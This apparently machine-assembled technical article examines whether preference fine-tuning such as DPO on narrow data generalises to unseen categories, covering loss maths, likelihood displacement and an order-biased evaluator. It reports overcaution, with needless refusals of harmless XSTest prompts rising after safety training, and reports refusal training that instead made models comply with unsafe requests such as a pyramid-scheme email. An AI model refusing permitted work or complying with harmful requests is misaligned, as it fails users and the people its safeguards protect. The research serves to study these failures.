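# Whether preference-based fine-tuning on narrow data generalises to unseen categories

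## How preference pairs change a model, and what an unseen category is

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a language model after its main training. Developers collect prompts, attach two answers to each, mark one as better, and train the model to favour it. They use the method to make models more helpful, change their tone, or make them refuse dangerous requests. Such judgements are relatively scarce and expensive to collect, as Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues point out in *KTO* (2024). The pairs often cover only a narrow class of prompts, such as one kind of harm, one language, or one sort of choice. Experiments differ a good deal on whether the change in behaviour extends to prompts outside that class.

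OpenAI's developer guide gives an example of a preference pair in which a user asks how cold San Francisco is today. The preferred answer is a short forecast with a high of 68°F and a low of 57°F, each also given in Celsius. The non-preferred answer is a single sentence saying that it is not particularly cold. Suppose a developer trains a model on 500 such pairs, all about the weather. The model will very probably include figures in its answers about the weather, but it is not obvious whether it will also do so when a user asks how crowded the Sunday trains are. This uncertainty matters more when the training pairs reward refusals to help with hacking and the next user wants help with hurting someone.

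### From imitation to comparison

The simplest way to change a model's answers is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer supplies good answers, and training raises the probability of each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in them. SFT has no penalty for bad answers. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the better answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons. The worse answers also became more probable, and some ended up more probable than the better ones. This is likely because the two answers to a prompt share a topic and a conversational style, so training on one also raises the probability of the other.

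A preference pair supplies the missing contrast. It consists of a prompt x, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻; the words "chosen" and "rejected" are standard, and Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, define them in the same way. The method that recurs most often in the experiments below is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO starts from a model that has usually gone through SFT already. It keeps one frozen copy, the reference model, and trains another copy to minimise the following loss on each pair:

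loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the whole answer y after the prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the reference model assigns to it. Logarithms are natural. Each of the two terms in the square brackets is a log-ratio, which is positive if the answer has become more probable since the start of training and negative if it has become less probable. The developer sets β, a positive constant. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The whole quantity inside σ is called the margin, and β times an answer's log-ratio is called that answer's implicit reward.

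The formula comes from the older Bradley–Terry model of human choice, in which the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another is σ of the difference between their rewards. Rafailov and colleagues considered a language model that maximises reward minus a penalty, scaled by β, for moving away from the reference model. The best such model gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ × e^(reward/β). Solving for the reward gives β × log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so this term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, which gives the loss above. DPO therefore does not need a separate reward model.

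At the start of training the two copies are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, the margin is 0, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is ln 2 = 0.693. Suppose that after some updates the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected answer has one of −3. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, σ(0.5) is 0.622, and the loss is 0.474. A log-ratio of +2 means that the chosen answer is about 7.4 times as probable as before, which for a 100-token answer is an average increase of roughly 2% per token. The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so values of −1 and −6 would also give 0.474, even though the chosen answer would have become less probable.

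β governs how far the model must move. With β = 0.5, a difference of 1 between the log-ratios would be enough for the same margin of 0.5, where β = 0.1 required a difference of 5. A high β thus keeps the model near its earlier behaviour. OpenAI's service accepts values from 0 to 2 and describes the higher ones as more conservative.

Each pair changes the model less as the model learns to separate the preferred response from the rejected one. The gradient, which determines the size and direction of the update, contains the factor β × σ(−margin). The σ part is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.378 at 0.5, and 0.018 at 4, so pairs that the model orders wrongly produce large updates, while pairs it already separates well produce almost none. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important, since a version without it could make the model degenerate. When the data is narrow, however, the weighting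 means that once the model separates its training pairs by any cue, further training does very little to make it find a better one.

Later experiments also use three related methods. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), from Ethayarajh and colleagues, trains on single answers labelled desirable or undesirable instead of pairs. It moves their log-ratios up or down relative to the model's average drift from the reference model. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), from Hong and colleagues, drops the reference model and the separate SFT stage. It adds a term to the SFT loss on the chosen answer that favours higher odds for the chosen answer than for the rejected one. The third method, which is older, trains a separate reward model on the comparisons. It then uses PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train the language model on its own answers, rewarding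 high scores and penalising divergence from the reference model.

### Why an update on one prompt changes the answer to another

A language model has no separate compartment for weather questions. The same weights produce every answer, so an update that changes one answer will in general disturb others. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out how much. After one small update on a training prompt x, the change in the model's log-probabilities on some other prompt x′ is approximately

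change on x′ ≈ −η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x)

where η is the learning rate, G is the push that the loss exerts on the training example, A adjusts for the probabilities that the model already assigns on x′, and K measures similarity. Two prompts are similar in this sense if the weight changes that alter the output on one also alter the output on the other. SFT and DPO differ mainly in G. In DPO it is a pair of opposed pushes, up on the chosen answer and down on the rejected one. The formula describes a single step, and using it over a whole training run requires K to change slowly, which usually holds for fine-tuning at a small learning rate.

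A simple demonstration uses images of handwritten digits. Updating a small network on a picture of a 4 makes it more confident that other pictures of 4s are 4s, which is the desired transfer. The update also raises the probability of "4" for some pictures of 9s, because the two digits look alike, but has little effect on pictures that resemble neither. How the update spreads depends on which pictures the network treats as similar, and these may not match the categories a person would draw.

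Refusal training similarly affects requests that resemble the harmful training prompts, including harmless ones that the model should answer. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), researchers removed the harmful part of harmful training prompts, leaving harmless remnants such as a request for the steps to open an office filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally. Models that had gone through refusal training refused many of these remnants, but the refusal rate fell as the researchers reworded them to be less like the original prompts.

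*RAS* (2026) computed a "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal activity that goes with refusing, from each of five prompt sets. It then measured how closely unsafe prompts from all five sets aligned with each direction. The mean alignment was 0.351 when the prompts came from the set used to compute the direction and 0.334 when they came from a different set. So the model represents quite different unsafe prompts in a similar way, which is necessary for training on some of them to affect the rest. The experiment does not establish that such training would affect the rest, because it compared representations and did not train a model on one set and test it on another.

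### What the pairs leave open

Shared weights explain why something transfers, but they do not determine what. In the hacking example, a model could satisfy every pair by learning to refuse whenever its answer would help someone do harm, but also by refusing everything about computers, or everything that begins with "how do I". If all 500 pairs fit all three rules, a model following any one of them can reach the same low loss, and only prompts from outside the training data can distinguish the rules. A question about poison would test the first rule, and a question about installing a printer would test the second.

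The general name for this is underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) applies the term to any training procedure that could return many different predictors with similar error on data like the training data. Tests on such data cannot distinguish these predictors, which may behave quite differently on other data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) adds that a feature that was predictive in training can become irrelevant or misleading elsewhere. Learning from preferences has the same problem. A reward model has to infer one scale of quality from many comparisons, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes that inference as underdetermined for cases the data does not cover.

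Some of these ambiguities are harmless. Rafailov and colleagues proved that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best model. The harmful ambiguities concern features of the answers or the prompt layout. In the weather pair, the preferred answer has figures, but it is also longer and uses two temperature scales. Length would be a spurious feature if it accompanied the better answers without making them better. In tasks where the model compares two answers, their order can also be a spurious feature. Developers can rule out some wrong rules by including pairs that contradict them, but only if they think of those rules first. For example, pairs in which the chosen answer helps with an innocent computer question contradict a rule of refusing everything about computers.

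### Degrees of "unseen"

Papers on transfer use "unseen" for tests that vary widely in difficulty. The easiest kind keeps the trained category but changes the items, for example by asking about the weather in another city. *The Value Axis* (2026) provides an example. Researchers used DPO at β = 0.1 to train 50 copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model, each to pick one particular item, such as a bolt cutter, from four or five options. They then tested each copy on 160 prompts whose other options had never appeared in training. The copies picked the preferred item 88% of the time, up from 27%, which was close to chance. This is a strong result, but the preferred item and the form of the task were the same as in training.

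The next case is a new category in the same format, such as a question about trains after training on weather, or about violence after training on cybercrime. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) ran the second of these tests in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, and most of the experiments in this reference are of this general kind. Generalisation to the new category is far from guaranteed. In *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026), which covered preferences about risk, social matters, time and decision-making, training on 1,000 examples of one type gave the best accuracy on that type but generalised poorly to the other three. Training on a mixture of types gave more even results, with slightly lower accuracy on each.

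A test may also change the language or the form of the task. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that safety data in well-resourced languages contain useful knowledge, but that this knowledge does not transfer reliably to other languages without some training data in them. The evidence on task formats is more encouraging. In *Metis-SPECS*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained models that handle both images and text on pairs in which both answers were correct and only the layout of the rejected one was faulty. The test then required a different layout. Models trained with SFT learned the original layout fastest but did poorly on the new one. DPO was slower but transferred better, and a combination of the two losses did best. Because the pairs taught only layout, the same ranking may not hold for refusals.

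A new domain changes the topic, the kind of text and often the standard of quality. In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues trained models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. Judges preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones in about 61% of cases on Reddit and 36% on news. For PPO, the figures were 57% and 26%. These drops may not reflect a failure of transfer, because the human-written summaries also changed between the two tests. DPO held up better than PPO, but how much either had gained on news is unknown because the comparison left out the model from which they started. Rafailov and colleagues called for a more comprehensive study.

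These degrees depend on how much the training and test data have in common, and *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) ranks test protocols for planning problems similarly. The order of the degrees is only a rough guide to difficulty. Generalising to a closely related language may well be easier than generalising to a distant category in the same language. One test can also combine two degrees. In *Simplifications are Absolutists* (2025), for example, researchers used DPO to make a model's definitions of ambiguous words more complete. They trained it on prompts in a single style and tested it on 98 new words in three styles.

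An unseen category here is one absent from the fine-tuning data, even if it appeared in pretraining. Pretraining data drawn from a large part of the internet contains many examples of violence, trains and Swahili. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) warned that in image recognition, pretraining on labelled pictures can leak information about a supposedly unknown test domain. They recommended pretraining without labels, or not pretraining at all, and testing on several domains. Retraining a large language model from scratch for each experiment is impractical, but researchers can still test on several categories. It also helps to score the model on each category before fine-tuning.

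### Leaving out one category at a time

The most systematic way to test generalisation to unseen categories is to leave out each category in turn. If the preference pairs fall into five categories of harm, the experimenter trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this from the same starting model until each category has been left out once. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which concerns classifiers of malicious prompts, writes the score for category i as Metric(f trained on D without Dᵢ, Dᵢ), where D is all the data, Dᵢ is the data in category i, and f is the trained model. An ordinary random split would put pairs from every category in both the training and test sets, so it would test only new items from familiar categories.

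The held-out category must not influence any decision made while building the model. Under the standard protocol in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), researchers reserve 20% of each training domain for choosing the best model version, keep the test domain out of training, tuning and selection, and average results over three random seeds. Reporting only the mean across held-out categories can hide one in which transfer failed altogether. The survey *Domain Generalization* (2021) notes that some researchers report the result for the worst held-out domain instead, and this is arguably the figure that matters for safety training.

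*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) includes a small example of an unseen category. The researcher was training a model to decline questions that no available evidence could settle. Of the 540 training cases, 24 concerned sports, which was also one of three test domains. The researcher deleted those 24 cases and retrained the model four times. Performance was measured with Youden's J, scaled so that 100 is perfect discrimination between two classes of question and 0 is chance. Scores on sports ranged from 83 to 100, the same range as with the sports cases included. The lowest score fell from 62 to 46 on cryptocurrency questions and from 75 to 54 on weather questions, though the best runs still reached 100. Because runs of the same recipe varied this much, a single training run is weak evidence about transfer.

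Leaving out a category also shrinks the training set, so a fair comparison should hold the number of pairs constant. If one dataset supplied all five categories, the held-out prompts will still share its authors' habits of phrasing with the training prompts. For this reason, *When Benchmarks Lie* compares leaving out attack categories with leaving out entire datasets. Leaving out one category also means training on all the others, which is fairly broad data. Training on one category and testing on the rest is a harder test, and it is closer to what "narrow data" means.

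### Measures of transfer

The measure that takes the least compute is ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen answer has a higher implicit reward than the rejected one. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) builds its theory of generalisation on how often a model makes this distinction correctly on new samples. The measure requires no generated text, so it can count a pair as correct even when the model is much more likely to write the rejected answer. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −60 and the rejected answer −40, and training moves them by +2 and −3, as in the worked example. The pair now counts as correctly ranked, but the log-probabilities are −58 and −43, so the model is still about three million times as likely to write the rejected answer as the chosen one.

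Measuring how often a behaviour appears in generated text avoids this problem. The experimenter has the model answer held-out prompts and counts refusals, toxic sentences, or whatever else the training was meant to change. Karouzos and colleagues, for example, define a safety score as the share of answers that an automatic moderation system does not flag.

When quality is a matter of degree, researchers tend to use the win rate, the percentage of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed alternative. The judge is often another language model (an LLM judge), and its instructions can change the result. When Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO summaries with PPO summaries, human raters preferred the DPO ones 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 47% of the time under a simple instruction and 54% of the time when the instruction also asked which summary was more concise.

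Any of these scores can be used to calculate two summary figures. The generalisation gap, which Karouzos and colleagues use with win rates, is the score on the trained category minus the score on the held-out one. The share of the gain transferred is the gain on the held-out category divided by the gain on the trained one. Chen and colleagues combine the same two gains into a Generalization Factor. With their usual weighting, it equals 5GH / (4G + H), where G is the gain on the trained distribution and H is the gain outside it. The factor is low whenever either gain is low.

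The gap and the share can point in opposite directions, as these invented percentages show:

| Model | Trained category, before → after | Held-out category, before → after | Gap after training (points) | Share of gain transferred | Generalization Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 → 90 | 35 → 60 | 30 | 0.50 | 27.8 |
| B | 40 → 60 | 50 → 52 | 8 | 0.10 | 2.4 |
| C | 40 → 42 | 35 → 38 | 4 | 1.50 | 2.7 |

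Model B's held-out score was already 50 before training and hardly moved, whereas half of model A's large improvement carried over to the held-out category. Model B still appears to generalise much better when the two are compared by the gap, which ignores their starting scores. Real models also start with unequal scores across categories. Karouzos and colleagues measured a 29-point gap between Reddit and news summaries for Llama-3.1-8B before any fine-tuning.

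The share can also mislead. Model C's share of 1.50 looks excellent, but it rests on gains of 2 and 3 points, which a different random seed might erase. Shares above 1 do occur in practice. In *Simplifications are Absolutists*, the coverage of word senses rose by 3.28 points on the trained prompt style and by 6.32 and 6.79 points on the two others, which gives shares of 1.9 and 2.1. The share is meaningless when training fails to improve the trained category, and a held-out category that starts at 95% can gain at most 5 points, however well the training transfers. Judging transfer therefore requires four scores, one for each category before and after training, and several published experiments omit at least one of them.

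## Refusal training that lowered the refusal rate

Preference training can fail on the category it covers, and the failure can then generalise to new prompts. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train two models to refuse unsafe requests, but both refused much less often afterwards.

The researchers used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, small open models that already refused most unsafe requests. They took 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of such requests, and split them at random into about 370 for training and 65 for testing. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals counted as better. If both answers had the same label, the reward model PairRM picked the better one. The researchers then trained each model for one pass through its own training pairs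 at β = 0.1.

On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Razin and colleagues report similar drops on the test prompts. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain these drops, because nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness. The test prompts were new items from the same benchmark, so they were unseen only in the weakest sense.

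The refusal rate seems to have fallen because the chosen and rejected answers were so alike. The models already refused most prompts, so both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs. For example, one prompt asked for an email inviting retired women to join a pyramid scheme. Llama's chosen answer declined and offered other help, and its rejected answer did the same in slightly different words. After training, Llama wrote the email. Breaking ties between near-identical refusals at random, instead of using PairRM's choices, gave similar results, so those choices were probably not the cause.

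### How both answers can lose probability

Since only the difference between the two log-ratios counts, −5 and −10 give the same DPO loss as the +2 and −3 of the earlier worked example. The effect on the model is very different, as the following invented case shows. Suppose that each answer starts with a probability of 10% and β is 0.1:

| Log-ratios (chosen, rejected) | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | Loss |
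|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 (before training) | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.693 |
| +2, −3 | 73.9% | 0.5% | 25.6% | 0.474 |
| −5, −10 | 0.07% | 0.0005% | 99.93% | 0.474 |

Judged by the loss, the model in the last row has learned the preference, yet it almost never writes either answer. Razin and colleagues call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls along with the loss. They call the displacement benign if the probability moves to answers about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

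It may seem odd that training would reach the last row, since each update pushes the chosen answer up. The same update also pushes the rejected answer down, and the two answers share weights. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, worked out the net effect of one small step:

change in log π(y⁺|x) ∝ |g⁺|² − g⁺·g⁻

g⁺ is the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability, the direction of weight change that raises it fastest, and g⁻ is the same for the rejected answer. The first term is the direct effect of raising the chosen answer's log-probability. The second is the side effect of lowering the rejected answer's, which grows with the similarity of the two gradients. If g⁺ = (1, 0) and g⁻ = (2, 1), the result is 1 − 2 = −1, so the chosen answer becomes less probable. The matching expression for the rejected answer, g⁺·g⁻ − |g⁻|², gives 2 − 5 = −3.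 The rejected answer's log-probability therefore falls further than the chosen answer's, and the loss decreases as intended even though both answers become less probable.

Jian and colleagues observed a milder version in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model. The probability of the chosen answers rose slowly at first and later declined, while that of the rejected answers fell throughout. A check early in training could therefore miss the problem.

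### Preferring "No" to "Never"

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so any probability the two answers lose must go to other answers. To find out which ones, Razin and colleagues reduced the problem to a single prompt with one-word answers. Each prompt asks whether the model would make a given statement. One example, from slides by Razin (2025) also titled *Unintentional Unalignment*, is a statement that bad deeds are sometimes necessary for important goals. A developer who wants the model to disagree might use "No" as the chosen answer and "Never" as the rejected one.

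After a short round of SFT on suitable one-word answers, the researchers ran 100 steps of DPO on each of ten prompts, in separate runs. In OLMo-1B, another small open model, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its steepest drop, averaged over the runs. By the fifth step, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average. "Yes" was among the three fastest-rising tokens in all eight runs in which the loss fell steadily.

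This reversal had ended by step 25, when most of the probability had moved to a lower-case "no" with a space before it, which the model treats as a separate token. It was also not universal. In Gemma-2B, "No" had gained the most probability by the fifth step, and words such as "yes" and "Yeah" were prominent in only a few of the ten runs. The example proves that a preference between two negative answers can promote a positive one, but not that it usually does.

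A model scores each possible next token by comparing its internal state with a fixed-length vector for that token, called an unembedding. Training on the pair moves the internal state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which raises the score of any token whose vector points the same way. In a hypothetical example, the vectors have two coordinates, the first running from negative to positive meaning and the second from emphatic to plain. If "No" is (−2, 1), "Never" is (−3, −1) and "Yes" is (2, 1), then "No" minus "Never" is (1, 2). If only the internal state moves, the score of "Yes" changes in proportion to 2 + 2 = 4, that of "No" to −2 + 2 = 0, and that of "Never" to −3 − 2 = −5. "Yes" gains most, although it isn't in the pair, because subtracting one negative word from another removes most of the negative meaning.

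Measurements on real models fit this picture fairly well. In OLMo-1B, the difference between the two vectors had a component of length 1.62 along "No" and a perpendicular component of length 2.26. The imbalance was far greater in Gemma-2B, at 0.16 and 3.14, but "Yes" rose less. The geometry therefore makes a catastrophic shift possible but does not determine its size.

Jian and colleagues instead argue that when the chosen answer loses probability, most of it moves to whichever answer was already the most likely. That probably cannot explain the refusal experiment on its own, because a model that refuses three-quarters of unsafe prompts presumably already gives a refusal the highest probability for most of them. *Unintentional Unalignment* extends its theory to answers longer than one token, although Jian and colleagues wrote that the theory assumes single-token answers. That extension produced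 the paper's most practical tool.

### A score for finding the harmful pairs

Razin and colleagues wanted to find the pairs that would cause displacement before training on them. Their measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, uses the vector that a model computes at each position of an answer before it picks the next token. Let H⁺ be the sum of these vectors over the chosen answer and H⁻ the sum over the rejected one. Then

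CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − |H⁺|²

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. The formula matches the expression above for one training step, except that the sign is reversed and hidden vectors replace gradients. If H⁺ is (1, 0) and H⁻ is (2, 1), the score is +1, which again predicts a fall. The formula simplifies the underlying theorem by setting every coefficient to 1. On average, a little over 69% of those coefficients were positive in the models and data the researchers examined.

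The CHES score was nevertheless a good predictor. The researchers ranked pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of general requests, by their CHES scores and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. In every model, the higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen answers lost. Two simpler measures of similarity failed this test, including edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other).

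For the refusal data, the researchers normalised the scores for answer length and kept only the lowest-scoring 5% of pairs, about 18 of 370. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals had tended to score high, and training on either type alone also reduced refusals. The researchers compared the filtered data with two other remedies. One added an SFT term on the chosen answer to the DPO loss, and the other replaced the pairs with human-labelled ones that each contained one refusal and one non-refusal.

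| Training | Change in chosen answers' log-probability, Gemma | Same, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

The third row is surprising because the models refused more often even though the chosen refusals still lost a great deal of probability. That probability presumably went to other refusals. Filtering made the displacement harmless but did not stop it. The log-probability of the chosen answer is therefore a poor guide to behaviour, even on the training prompts.

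Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more brought the drop back. One pass over 18 pairs involves far fewer updates than one pass over 370, so a run on 18 randomly selected pairs would be a useful control. Either way, the advice to pair a refusal with an answer that complies seems sound, since it also agrees with the result on the human-labelled data.

### How later work changed the picture

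Few researchers now doubt that displacement happens, but whether it does harm is less settled. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that describe it, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-probability of both answers also fell on test data.

Refusal training does not always lower the refusal rate. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO on safety pairs raised the share of safe answers from 85.95% to 94.22% on WildChat, a collection of user conversations, and from 96.00% to 97.04% on the safety dataset BeaverTails. But the model also became too cautious. On XSTest's harmless prompts, which sound dangerous, the share without a needless refusal fell from 91.84% to 80.67%. Razin and colleagues did not claim that their result was universal, and they thought displacement was often benign in general instruction following.

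There is even evidence that some displacement helps. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and compared their answers to 433 varied prompts with those of other models. Raising the likelihood of the better answers did not consistently make a model more likely to win these comparisons. Slightly lower likelihoods were associated with more varied output and better generalisation to new prompts, but lowering them too far made performance worse. This is a reason to doubt fixes whose only benefit is keeping the chosen answers probable.

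The most common repair adds an SFT term with weight α to the DPO loss. According to Shi and colleagues, Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron both used it. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) showed in *Rethinking DPO* why α is hard to set. The upward push on the chosen answer has weight β × σ(−margin) + α. With the common values β = 0.1 and α = 1, the DPO part can't exceed 0.1, so the SFT part is at least ten times as strong. As the margin grows, the DPO part shrinks while the SFT part stays constant, and training comes to resemble plain imitation. In the paper's simple illustration, α = 0.1 was too weak to correct DPO, and α = 10 moved the model far from its reference.

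An alternative called DPO-Positive (DPOP) adds a penalty only when the chosen answer falls below its reference probability. Cho and colleagues objected that the loss can still be minimised by pushing the rejected answer's probability towards zero. Their own method, Bounded-DPO, prevents this by replacing that probability in the loss with a mixture, λπ(y⁻|x) + (1 − λ)π₀(y⁻|x), where λ lies between 0 and 1. The mixture never drops below (1 − λ) times the rejected answer's reference probability, so beyond some point the loss can fall only if the chosen answer becomes more probable. If the loss on a single pair falls at every step, the chosen answer must keep at least (1 − λ) of its original probability. With λ = 0.5 it keeps at least half, whereas a log-ratio of −5 leaves less than 1%. The guarantee does not directly extend to a large dataset, because the average loss can fall while the loss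 on one pair rises.

Other proposals change the loss. Jian and colleagues combine SFT with a penalty on pairs whose rejected answer has the larger gradient. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to the lack of normalisation in DPO's implicit reward and adds a term to correct it. *ACPO* (2026) applies asymmetric constraints to models that handle images and text.

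*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against filtering out difficult pairs and for changing how the model trains on them. Its method, MixDPO, outperformed both DPOP and the SFT term for a Llama model trained on UltraFeedback. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) likewise argues that ambiguous pairs contain information that a DPO-style loss uses badly. Both papers could be right about general requests without contradicting the refusal result, because UltraFeedback pairs may differ in many useful ways, while a model can learn little from two near-identical refusals.

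### Pirate speech that appeared only with a cue

An informal replication in a 2026 forum comment suggests that a model can also learn a preference without displaying the behaviour. The chosen answers came from a model told to talk like a pirate, and the rejected answers were ordinary. DPO on these pairs did not make Qwen3-30B talk like a pirate in general, which matched an earlier finding by another participant. The commenter then added a sentence to every training and test prompt, asking the model to play a fictional character. With this cue, the model answered like a pirate on about 60% of held-out prompts.

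The commenter's explanation is that the model must represent the difference between the answers in each training pair as a difference in pirate speech. Pirate speech must also be close enough to the model's existing behaviour that a larger margin on the training pairs produces it in new answers. A request to play a character brings it closer, so a modest shift is enough.

The comment is weak evidence. The successful run reportedly used Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, so size may account for part of the improvement. The earlier participant had found that lowering β also produced some pirate speech, but inconsistently and with broken output on ordinary prompts.

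The refusal and pirate experiments are both reasons to check first what text the model generates on the trained category. Llama's refusal rate, which the training was meant to raise, fell by 41 points on its training prompts. If it had also fallen by 40 points on a held-out category, the ratio used to measure transfer would have been 0.98, and a training failure would have looked like almost perfect transfer.

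## An evaluator that learned the order of the answers

A model can also appear to have learned a preference because of how the test presents the answers. Kirin (2026) found an error of this kind in the first version of *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*. That version, from April 2026, described an evaluator that picked the reply people preferred in 95.2% of test pairs, but the preferred reply had always come first. When Kirin showed the same evaluator every pair in both orders and averaged the scores, its accuracy was 64.7%.

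The evaluator is a small network that reads the internal activity of a language model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. Ouro is a looped transformer that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. The evaluator takes Ouro's activity for two replies and produces a score, s(first, second). It picks the first reply if the score is positive and the second if it is negative. Kirin trained the evaluator on 50,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and tested it on 8,552 others. Ouro stayed frozen during training, so the evaluator is best thought of as a very small reward model.

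The evaluator's accuracy was 94.9% in a rerun of the original test, which put the preferred reply first, and fell to 19.2% when the preferred reply came second. The evaluator picked the first reply in both orders for 75.8% of pairs. These figures imply that it was right in both orders for only about 19% of pairs and wrong in both for about 5%.

### Separating content from order

Write c for the chosen reply and r for the rejected one. Two scores per pair are enough to separate the effect of the replies from the effect of their places:

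content part = ½ × [ s(c,r) − s(r,c) ]

order part = ½ × [ s(c,r) + s(r,c) ]

Suppose s(c,r) = 2.0 and s(r,c) = 0.4. The content part is 0.8 and the order part is 1.2. Both scores are positive, so the evaluator picks the first reply in either order. A test that always puts the chosen reply first counts this pair as correct, and a test in random order counts it as correct half the time. Averaging over both orders leaves only the content part, which is positive, so the pair counts as correct because of the replies' content rather than their order.

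In the real evaluator, the order part was on average 1.5 times as large as the content part. The order part's mean, which Kirin calls the order offset, was +1.26. Putting the replies in random order would have given an accuracy of 57.1%, well below 64.7%, because the offset still affects each score even when it favours neither reply overall.

The first version had included a swap test. Kirin reversed 100 pairs and found that the scores moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.94, which seemed to show that the evaluator was responding to the replies. But adding a constant to every score does not change a correlation. Three invented pairs with an offset of 1.26 illustrate the problem:

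| Pair | Content part | Score with chosen reply first | Score with chosen reply second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.06 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.76 | 0.76 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0.96 | 1.56 |

The correlation between the last two columns is exactly −1, yet the evaluator prefers the first reply in all six scores. It would get all three pairs right on the fixed-order test, including the third, where the content part of its score favours the wrong reply.

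### A bias that random training order did not prevent

The training code swapped the replies at random, and only the test order was fixed, so the training labels did not favour the first reply. Kirin does not explain why the offset arose, but the evaluator's design allowed it. The evaluator passes the difference between the two replies through a nonlinear network, and nothing forces the output to change sign when the difference does.

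The offset also came and went during training:

| Passes through the data | Accuracy, chosen reply first | Accuracy, random order | Accuracy, both orders averaged | Order offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 61.4% | 63.7% | +0.53 |
| 2 | 94.9% | 57.1% | 64.7% | +1.26 |
| 3 | 88.6% | 61.1% | 65.0% | +0.83 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 65.1% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 63.0% | 65.1% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

The evaluator's ability to judge content hardly changed after the second pass. The fixed-order test had selected the second checkpoint, which had the largest bias. The first version mistakenly reported this checkpoint as the best and attributed the later fall to the learning-rate schedule. Using such a test to decide when to stop training carries the same risk, even if the training data is perfectly balanced.

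In a later experiment, Kirin ruled out the offset by defining the score of a pair as ½ × [g(A,B) − g(B,A)], where g is a network that reads both replies. Swapping the replies then always reverses the sign of the score. This network picked the preferred reply in 65.6% of held-out pairs.

### Where order enters a preference experiment

Ordinary DPO does not have this problem because it scores each answer separately, given only the prompt. Listing the chosen answer first in every row of the data file would not affect training.

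The order of the options matters in DPO when the prompt contains them and the answer is "A" or "B". If "A" is the chosen answer in 70% of the training pairs, the model can lower its loss by favouring "A" everywhere, regardless of the options' content. If it learned nothing else, its loss would fall from 0.693 to a minimum of 0.611, at a margin of 0.85 in favour of "A". At β = 0.1, this margin requires a difference of 8.5 between the log-ratios, which multiplies the odds of "A" against "B" by almost 5,000. In a real run, the model would probably stop short of this and also learn something from the options, but a low β makes even a moderate imbalance potentially serious.

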